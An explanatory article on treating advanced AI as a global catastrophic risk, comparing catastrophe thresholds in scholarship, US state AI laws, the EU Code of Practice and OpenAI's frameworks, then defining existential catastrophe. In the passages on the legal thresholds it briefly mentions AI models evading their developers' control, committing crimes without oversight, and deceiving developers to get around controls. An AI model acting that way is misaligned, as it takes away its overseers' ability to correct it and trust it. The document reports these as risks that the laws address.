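# Global catastrophic risk as a way of discussing the long-run stakes of advanced AI

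## What does it mean to call advanced AI a global catastrophic risk?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human civilisation on a worldwide scale. Familiar examples are nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts, and since the early 2000s a growing number of scientists and philosophers have included advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among them. The best-known expression of that view is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. It states that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta.

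By putting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, the signatories claimed that its harm could reach everyone. They also claimed that governments have a duty to reduce the risk, as they already do for the other two through spending and treaties. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that countries had cooperated to reduce the nuclear danger and that AI called for the same level of effort. Few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and Hendrycks wanted conversations about AI to start early, like those nuclear scientists held before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

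The sentence doesn't give a probability, a date or an account of how AI might cause extinction, so the signatures show wide agreement on a limited claim. People can sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or think it more likely than not, and whether they fear terrorists with AI-designed viruses or AI systems that escape human control. This was deliberate. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree to it, and the organisers wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. The press release's headline puts the risk from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which a hasty reader could take to mean equally likely, but the signed sentence doesn't support that reading. The evidence for AI risk also differs from the evidence for pandemics and nuclear war.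 Pandemics have killed people throughout history and the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, but no AI system has yet caused a disaster of comparable size.

### Likelihood and consequence

Risk in the technical sense combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Baum (2009), in a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gives the usual definition, the product of probability and magnitude:

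R = p × H

Here p is the probability of the event and H is the harm if it happens. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a billion people has an expected toll of a million deaths. So does a one-in-ten chance of an event that would kill ten million. Baum adds that global catastrophic risks are the ones with the highest magnitude, whatever their probability. A recent example is Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), on a *Lancet* study that singles out malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats of extinction this century. By that account, both are unlikely but would do apocalyptic harm.

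*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, was the first large collective volume on the subject. It defines a global catastrophic risk only loosely, as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and later authors have drawn the line in different places. The editors divide the harm into scope, which is how many people an event would affect, and intensity, which is how badly it would affect each of them. In the foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees compares the reasoning about such risks to buying insurance.

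Astronomers can estimate p for asteroids from craters and surveys of the sky, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that researchers should study such risks anyway, because considering only dangers with good statistics would exclude many of the largest ones. They also count a risk as real, in a subjective sense, as long as people don't know enough to rule it out. In their example, a sensible person stays out of a cave that might hold a lion, even if the cave happens to be empty. This is a fair defence of taking AI seriously before there are data, but it doesn't help in choosing p, which matters a great deal when H is enormous. Raising p from one in a million to one in a thousand multiplies the expected harm by a thousand, and for AI both figures would rest on argument and judgement.

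Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, adds a factor that the simple product leaves out. Other things equal, a risk is more serious when human action can greatly raise or lower its probability. The public duty that the signatories of 2023 had in mind depends on this factor as much as on the scale of the harm, since governments could do little about a distant supernova that no one could prevent.

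### Framing, and what counts as advanced AI

Treating AI as a global catastrophic risk is a framing, a choice about which features of the subject to put first, and it affects which questions and remedies seem relevant. Someone who starts with catastrophe will ask what could go irreparably wrong, how likely it is and which safeguards would prevent it, and will tend to look for remedies in safety testing and international agreements. A labour economist might start with wages instead, and a civil rights lawyer with discrimination by automated systems, even if all three agree on the facts.

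Present harms and extinction risk may still compete for attention, and this was the main dispute over the 2023 statement. Critics, some of them at Human Rights Watch, argued that scientists should concentrate on the known harms of AI and that talk of extinction was a distraction. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected in particular to hearing the alarm from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies concerned. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. That is logically right, and the statement does not deny present harms. But Bostrom and Cirkovic defend comparing global risks precisely because attention is scarce and mitigation is costly. If they are right, putting one danger at the top of the list takes attention and money from the others, so its place there has to be justified.

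The word "advanced" also needs a definition. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every human intellectual activity, and Bostrom later used "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes how researchers have since moved towards "transformative AI", which is defined more by a system's effects on the world than by its level of intelligence. They did so partly because the older terms were vague and partly because a system might do catastrophic harm without being smarter than people at everything. Here, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, or comes close enough to transform society.

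At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems can complete, without help, many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. They still fail at a good deal of professional work. This progress has changed how some researchers talk about timing. The organisers of the 2023 statement spoke of future systems. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

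### How AI joined the list

Warnings about thinking machines are about as old as the computer. Information Age quotes a 1951 talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing told the audience to expect machines to "take control" at some stage. Good described how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea and named human extinction as one possible result. Burden and colleagues call all this extremely speculative, and Turing himself conceded that he lacked convincing positive arguments.

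Bostrom's 2002 paper systematically compared AI with other dangers. It roughly ranks the ways a sudden disaster might wipe out intelligent life, from most to least probable in his estimation. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, behind nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, and ahead of engineered viruses, natural disease and asteroids. His example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom presented the ranking as a basis for discussion. It had no statistics behind it, and it included risks as speculative as the simulation shutdown.

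Other early authors gave AI a smaller role. Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century* gave a widely quoted estimate that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Tickell doubted that figure in a review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, mentions super-intelligent robots among the threats. Rees (2003), *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article on the same theme from that spring, focuses on engineered viruses and lone attackers and never mentions AI. In the book, Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and likened the expectation of runaway machine intelligence to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

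A year later the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Posner classed AI with particle accelerators and nanotechnology as a possible source of scientific accidents, and wrote that people might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees" beside more intelligent robots. According to *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Posner seems to have known almost none of the earlier writing except Kurzweil's. That would make his warning largely independent, though not necessarily correct. Posner imagined self-aware robots rebelling against a less intelligent species, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that would pursue a badly chosen goal with great competence and no resentment. AI was not among the four risks that Posner examined closely, which *The Big One* (Parson 2007) lists as asteroid impacts,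 accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism.

The 2008 volume included a chapter on AI alongside those on better-known dangers. In a review, Baum was glad to see AI and nanotechnology included, because neither had strong institutional research behind it, and thought the likelihood of either risk was very hard to estimate. Baum also noted that AI, unlike most other risks on such lists, might either destroy humanity or, if its makers got it right, protect humanity from all the other risks.

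Institutions then took up the subject. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI, and Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Global Challenges Foundation worked with the Oxford institute on a report, Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks with infinite impact*. Donors from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where money does the most good, paid for part of the new research. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, soon after neural networks had begun to improve quickly, and Burden and colleagues credit the book and this progress together with drawing talent and funding to the subject. Even Rees had changed his view, and his 2015 article *How soon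 will robots take over the world?* warns that AI is bringing a post-human future closer, while conceding that scientists are "rotten forecasters".

In 2023 Rees signed the statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who lead companies that build advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. The White House press secretary told reporters that the risks had to be dealt with before the opportunities could be seized. The value of the company leaders' signatures as evidence is disputable. They know their systems better than most outsiders do, but they also gain when the public believes those systems to be immensely powerful, and some commentators suspected a public relations exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour.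 This objection is weaker against the academic signatories, many of whom had no such stake. Even so, a long list of signatories shows only that informed people take the danger seriously, not how probable it is.

### One concept for several futures

Many of the changes advanced AI might bring would not look like a disaster with a death toll. Two labels are useful for these changes, though neither is an established technical term. The *economic future* is how advanced AI changes growth, work, and the distribution of income and ownership. For example, an economy might grow very fast while wages fall and most of the gains go to the owners of AI systems. The *relational future* is how people will live with AI systems and with one another. It covers companionship and dependence, how much authority people give to advice from machines, and the standing of AI systems, including whether anyone owes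 them moral consideration.

The concept of global catastrophic risk covers some of these matters. Bostrom and Cirkovic name economic collapse and worldwide tyranny among their candidate catastrophes, so the category extends beyond weapons and disease. But collapse is one narrow kind of economic change. Risk, measured as probability times harm, would count only the losses from a transformation that enriched some people and impoverished others. Changes in relations between people and machines are even harder to fit into the concept, because people disagree about which of them would be harmful.

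*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) addresses a version of this problem when it asks whether its collection of dangers makes sense as a single topic, or is as ill-conceived as a book on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. It defends the grouping partly because the dangers share causes and effects. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and other particles into the atmosphere and alter the climate, and in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes from the breakdown of social order. It also gives a practical reason, which is that people who want to set priorities have to compare risks. Both reasons apply well enough to an AI system that helps to start a war or a pandemic. They leave open whether a concept made for comparing disasters can also cover who will own AI systems, who will earn a living alongside them, and how far people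 should trust them.

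## How much harm makes a catastrophe?

Definitions of catastrophe differ widely in how much harm they require. Scholars of global catastrophic risk have set the minimum at anywhere from 10 million deaths to a quarter of humanity, while the United States Congress has written a definition with no figure. Since 2025, American states have also used the term "catastrophic risk" in AI laws, where the threshold is just over 50 people killed or seriously injured. The word "catastrophic" can therefore describe anything from an accident with about 50 victims to the collapse of industrial society.

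### Death tolls, shares of humanity and collapse

The best-known figures come from Bostrom and Cirkovic, who used two cases to set rough bounds on their loose definition. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would be too small to count as a global catastrophe. One that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, would count, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They left the thousandfold range in between vague and saw no need yet for an exact cut-off.

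Later readers have tended to leave out the vague part of the definition. In a review of the book, Baum gave the definition as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages. This is convenient, but it turns a clear example into a minimum. A disaster that killed 3 million people across several continents would be a borderline case under the original wording but would fall short under Baum's. Growth and inflation have also made the damage threshold smaller relative to the world economy. In 2008, $10 trillion was about a sixth of the world's yearly output, and it is now less than a tenth.

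Other authors measure deaths as a share of the population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) set the minimum at 10% of the human population, and Atkinson (1999) used 25%. With a little over 8 billion people alive today, these come to about 800 million and 2 billion deaths. Unlike a fixed count, a share accounts for changes in population. Ten million deaths would have been about 2% of humanity in the mid-fourteenth century but are little more than 0.1% today.

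Maher and Baum in 2013, and Baum and Handoh in 2014, defined a global catastrophe without a numerical threshold, as an event that exceeds the resilience of human civilisation, meaning its capacity to absorb damage and recover, and so causes its collapse. Baum and Barrett included this definition alongside the numerical ones in a 2018 survey of the field. It comes closest to most researchers' main worry, whether farming, trade, medicine and government would keep working, but it is hard to apply in advance. Worldwide civilisation has never collapsed, so nobody knows how much damage it can take, and a death toll it could survive in one century might be too much in another. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this research, also defined the risks by their effect, but looked at the effect on humanity's very long-run course.

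Congress also defined the term without numbers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), applies it to the risk of events or incidents serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" across the world. The bill as introduced, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), read "harm, set back, or destroy". Removing "destroy" probably changed little, because anything that destroyed civilisation would also harm it.

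A second change went further, and concerned "global catastrophic and existential threats", the Act's separate term for the dangers that officials must study. In the introduced bill, such a threat had to be capable of harming or destroying civilisation worldwide or of causing human extinction. In the enacted text, "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" is enough, and American law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States. On a literal reading, a long national blackout could qualify even if it affected no other country. The Act also defines a "catastrophic incident" in explicitly national terms, covering casualties, damage, mass evacuations or disruption on a scale that severely affects the population, the economy, national morale or the work of government.

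Congress could use a loose definition because the Act puts its duties on officials. No company has to work out whether it has crossed a threshold, and no one pays a fine for misjudging it. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks and to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The research institute RAND wrote the first assessment.

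### Four tests

The definitions differ on which real events count as catastrophes. The death tolls below are rounded from standard historical and World Health Organization estimates, and some are very uncertain.

| | Deaths | Share of people then alive | At least 10 million deaths? | At least 10% of humanity? | Collapse of civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–100 million | 1–6% | Yes | No | No |
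| Second World War | 70–85 million | 3–4% | Yes | No | No |
| Covid-19 | 7 million reported; about 15 million excess deaths in 2020–21 | 0.1–0.2% | Depends on the count | No | No |
| Coronary heart disease, each year | about 9 million | 0.1% | Just under | No | No |

Neither the influenza nor the war killed close to a tenth of humanity. In 1918 that would have meant about 180 million deaths, well above even the highest estimates for the pandemic. The clearest candidate in recorded history is the Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of the world's people and killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans. Yet medieval Europe kept its kingdoms, its church and most of its towns. An event can therefore meet the 10% standard for a catastrophe without causing society to collapse, so the share of people killed is a poor stand-in for collapse.

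Whether Covid-19 killed enough people to count as a global catastrophe depends on how the deaths are counted. Governments reported about 7 million, which falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague. Excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal years, exceed their 10 million mark. The pandemic meets their definition on either count, because the International Monetary Fund estimated the lost output at well over $10 trillion. Congress passed the 2022 Act in the third year of the pandemic and listed "severe global pandemics" first among its examples, so its members presumably thought that something like Covid-19 could set civilisation back.

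Bostrom and Cirkovic also apply two different standards for calling a catastrophe "global". Their examples of past global catastrophes, each with more than 10 million deaths, include the An Shi and Taiping rebellions and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, all in China, as well as the famines of British India and the Nazi genocides. Most of these struck one country or region. In the same chapter, however, the editors sort risks on a grid by the number of people affected and the severity of the harm. There they reserve "global catastrophic" for harms that reach a large part of humanity or future generations, and classify genocide as a local harm. A regional disaster can therefore qualify for the list if enough people die, but the grid requires the harm to be widespread. Applying the grid's standard would remove several of the worst events in history from the list.

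### Steady deaths and slow harms

If only the number of deaths mattered, there would be a strong case for calling heart disease a global catastrophe. It kills more people in a decade than the Second World War did, and the yearly toll more than doubles if one adds strokes and other diseases of the blood vessels. Most of the definitions exclude it because they refer to an event or incident, and heart disease is a permanent feature of human health.

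There are better reasons than the wording to exclude heart disease. Societies have adapted to a steady death rate. Hospitals, pensions and life insurance assume that a certain number of people, most of them old, will die each year, and other people take over their work. Nine million unexpected deaths in three months, many of them among nurses, drivers and power-station engineers, would do damage far beyond the deaths. A risk is also something that may or may not happen, whereas next year's deaths from heart disease are close to certain. Doctors have good data on them and health ministries already budget for them, so a field that exists to draw attention to rare and neglected dangers can add little.

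Excluding chronic conditions such as heart disease from global catastrophic risks does not make the deaths they cause less bad. A person who wanted to save as many lives as possible might well choose to work on heart disease rather than asteroids, and the exclusion is no reason not to. Bostrom and Cirkovic left the question open. They accepted that the length of their list depends on how one separates and classifies chronic conditions, and they placed "Ageing?" near the Spanish flu on their grid.

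A harm can unfold slowly and still count as a catastrophe. The same list includes the destruction of the native American population by smallpox and other diseases after Europeans arrived, which took generations. The editors also treat climate change as a candidate. In 2008 they thought it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe for several decades, and saw the danger in the effects of emissions accumulating over many decades or even centuries. Heart disease kills at a steady rate and leaves a society roughly where it was the year before, whereas these harms build up and leave it worse off.

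The 2022 Act leaves less room for such processes. Its definition refers to events and incidents, and its examples include "sudden and severe changes to the climate", a phrase that poorly describes warming over a century. For AI, the choice between events and processes determines whether some of the most discussed dangers count as catastrophes. One of these is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. There might be no particular day on which anyone could say that the catastrophe had occurred.

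### Fifty people and a billion dollars

California passed the first American state law on catastrophic AI risk, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or the use of the model, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

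Two further conditions narrow this considerably. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
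- evade the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 covers injuries as well as deaths, so an incident could meet the threshold without killing anyone. Summaries often leave out the injuries. For example, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison of state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the Californian threshold as "50+ deaths".

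The law also excludes some harms regardless of size. It does not count harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not contribute materially, or harm from lawful activity of the federal government. If American forces lawfully used a frontier model in a war that killed a billion people, the war would be a catastrophe by every scholarly definition, but California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover the risk of it.

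SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about some accidents with fewer than 50 victims. It has a separate category of "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days of discovering it. One injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over the model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The figure of 50 chiefly determines which dangers a large developer has to assess in advance and describe in its published safety plan.

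The number has no deep basis. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and by the Assembly's September 2025 analysis it had fallen to more than 50. Lawmakers expected parts of the law to become outdated quickly, so they told the state's Department of Technology to advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the 50-person threshold has no scheduled review.

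New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. On 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which moved key definitions closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text of the amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and it also requires a single incident and one of the same three kinds of conduct. It does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so a stock market crash set off by an AI system could destroy a trillion dollars of wealth without reaching the threshold.

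At the start of December 2026, only California's definition is binding, because the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's law takes effect the same day with a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

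### Europe's list without a number

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of victims. It defines the term by the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and by their possible effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition, as quoted by Emergo by UL, also requires that these effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products and services that other companies build on a model. A harm spread thinly through thousands of applications could therefore qualify in Europe, while the American state laws would require a single incident with more than 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage.

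The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns this into working steps for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter describe it, in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, as a voluntary tool for meeting legal duties that bind providers whether or not they sign. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the examples in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) include major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

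The European approach differs most clearly from the American one on manipulation. A model that helped to swing an election by deceiving voters might injure no one and damage no property. It would then fall short of California's threshold, but in Europe manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code has to consider. This broader approach leaves more to the developer's discretion. CSET describes a cycle in which the developer estimates a risk, judges whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. Because the Code sets no number, two careful companies could judge the same risk differently and both be following it. The rules for reporting incidents are more exact. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity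 breach.

### One company, two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", meaning "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

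The framework sets further conditions for the capabilities that OpenAI tests most closely. There has to be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and a way to measure it. The harm must also be new, so that nobody could have done it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the outcome has to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the damage at once or have no feasible way to undo it. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it is irreversible. Mass unemployment that built up over ten years, and that governments could soften with taxes and benefits, would probably not qualify, however many people lost their jobs.

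In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under the Californian law and the European Code. The risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and the two figures for deaths differ by a factor of about 100. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach.

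The gap between the figures matters less in practice than it seems, because OpenAI tests what its models can do rather than estimating deaths. In the older framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk when it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The middle tier of the newer document has almost the same wording, so a model that reaches one level will normally reach the other, whether the harm being considered is 50 deaths or many thousands.

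### Seven orders of magnitude

The range from 50 people to 800 million spans slightly more than seven orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, since the larger number is 16 million times the smaller.

| Threshold | People | As a power of ten | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws in the US | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 10^1.7 | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | 10^3 to 10^4 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
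| Too small for Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10,000 dead | 10^4 | $10 billion |
| Large enough for Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million dead | 10^7 | $10 trillion |
| A tenth of humanity | About 800 million dead | 10^8.9 | None |
| A quarter of humanity | About 2 billion dead | 10^9.3 | None |

The sums of money are closer together, spanning four orders of magnitude. They also imply different prices for a life. One death corresponds to $1 million of damage in both of Bostrom and Cirkovic's cases, compared with about $20 million per death or serious injury in the state laws and something like $100 million per death in OpenAI's framework. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack shows how much the choice of scale can matter. It killed nobody directly, but an American government estimate put its cost at about $10 billion. That is ten times the figure in the state laws, if the losses count as property, but it is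 also the amount that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave for a disaster too small to consider.

The thresholds differ largely because each author needs the number for a different purpose. A regulator needs a rule that works before the worst happens. If a law applied only to the collapse of civilisation, there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. New York can fine a large developer for failures such as not filing a report or not following its own safety plan, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are tiny compared with the damage from a global disaster, but they may be enough to make a company take precautions and keep records in ordinary times.

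A low threshold also makes sense because the same capability can cause very different amounts of harm. A model that could help someone release a pathogen that killed 60 people might, with a more contagious pathogen or worse luck, help to kill millions. The capability is the part a developer can test for and control. State lawmakers could set the threshold low and still exclude trivial cases by limiting the law to weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes and loss of control. Bostrom and Cirkovic instead accept any cause, from volcanoes to tyranny, and rely on the size of the harm to keep the subject manageable.

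The requirement of a single incident helps the regulator in a similar way. An incident has a time and a place, so officials can count the victims, trace the model's part in it and set a reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York. If fifty people died in different cities over a year, and each death had several causes, the company and the state would argue about whether the model was responsible for any of them. But the requirement also excludes scattered harm. If a model helped to kill one person in each of 200 unconnected cases, no case would reach the threshold, even if the pattern had been foreseeable.

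A threshold of 50 deaths is of little use to someone who studies the survival of civilisation. It would include thousands of air crashes, ferry sinkings, factory fires and floods, few of which would reveal anything about how a worldwide society fails. A high threshold confines the subject to disasters too large for neighbouring countries and existing institutions to put right, and it allows comparison between hazards as different as plague and war. But a higher threshold also leaves fewer past cases to study. Historians can name dozens of events that killed at least 10 million people, perhaps one or two that killed at least a tenth of humanity, and none that caused worldwide civilisation to collapse, so any estimate of how likely such a collapse is has to rest largely on argument.

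The thresholds also limit what anyone can infer from an official finding. Under California's law, a developer could truthfully report a material catastrophic risk without implying any danger to civilisation. It could also truthfully report no such risk while its products contributed to harms that build up over many years, because the law does not cover those harms. Expert forecasts need equally careful reading, since they depend partly on the threshold used in the question.

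## How does a global catastrophe differ from an existential one?

A global catastrophe is existential only if humanity can never recover from it. The thresholds for deaths and dollars measure the damage an event does, but whether it is existential depends on what remains possible afterwards. A war that killed three billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be existential if later generations rebuilt what it had destroyed. A global tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if it took power without bloodshed.

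### Bostrom's two grids

In the 2002 paper that gave "existential risk" its present meaning, Bostrom sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

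Some terrible events fall outside that definition. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as global but endurable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the scheme for treating genocide as a local harm and for ranking mass suffering across the planet below extinction. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk can still be unacceptable, which answers a charge of indifference, but he does rank existential risks as more serious than any others of equal probability.

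The six boxes also left out time. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added two levels of scope, for harms that reach many generations and for those that reach all or nearly all of them. Severity now ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. On this grid, an existential risk is crushing and affects almost every future generation. A brief world tyranny does not qualify because it ends too soon, and neither does the permanent loss of cultural heritage, because it is endurable. The revised definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

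The word "premature" is there because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. Bostrom counts such an ending as a success if people have achieved a good part of what they could by then. Both definitions also refer to intelligent life that began on Earth rather than to *Homo sapiens*, so the replacement of humans by AI systems or another successor is not automatically a catastrophe. Whether it is one depends on what the successor is like.

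### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which he says can take three forms.

Unlike extinction, an unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but without civilisation. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, so that the survivors' descendants never get back to where they were. A collapse counts as existential only if it is permanent.

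In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. According to an EA Forum entry on the subject, Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A few people may force one on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Competition, for example, may trap everyone in a way of life that nobody wants. Or most people may be content with the dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes some of Ord's examples of this last kind, including a world that never recognises some grave injustice and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Bostrom describes a similar case, a rich and capable future with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

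An existential catastrophe doesn't have to look like a disaster at the time. Ord dates it to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. He would even include a permanent halt to technological progress at today's level, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer right away, but has lost most of what life could have offered. Many people would hesitate to call such a halt a catastrophe, and the example shows how much the concept depends on a view of what humanity ought to become.

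### How much must be lost, and who could tell?

Ord leaves the threshold vague, and requires only that the greater part of humanity's potential has gone and very little remains. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, tries to be more exact. Greaves takes immediate, painless extinction as the benchmark for a total loss and measures other events against it:

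fraction lost = (V − V_C) / (V − V_X)

V is the expected value of the future as things stand, meaning the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by probability. V_C is the expected value if the event happens, and V_X is the expected value if humanity dies out now. An event is existential when the fraction is large. Greaves suggests a cut-off of 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. For example, a collapse that left a 40% chance of full recovery, and otherwise a future worth nothing, would destroy 60% of the expected value. It would count as existential with the 50% cut-off but not with the 90% one.

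Another difficulty is how to measure humanity's potential. It might mean the best future still possible, but then almost nothing would reduce it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as before, yet it would be odd to deny that this was an existential catastrophe. Expected value gives a more sensible answer, because a much worse future is now 99% likely. Greaves also considers measuring potential by what humanity could achieve if it acted as well as possible, but rejects this because people will not act well in a lasting tyranny.

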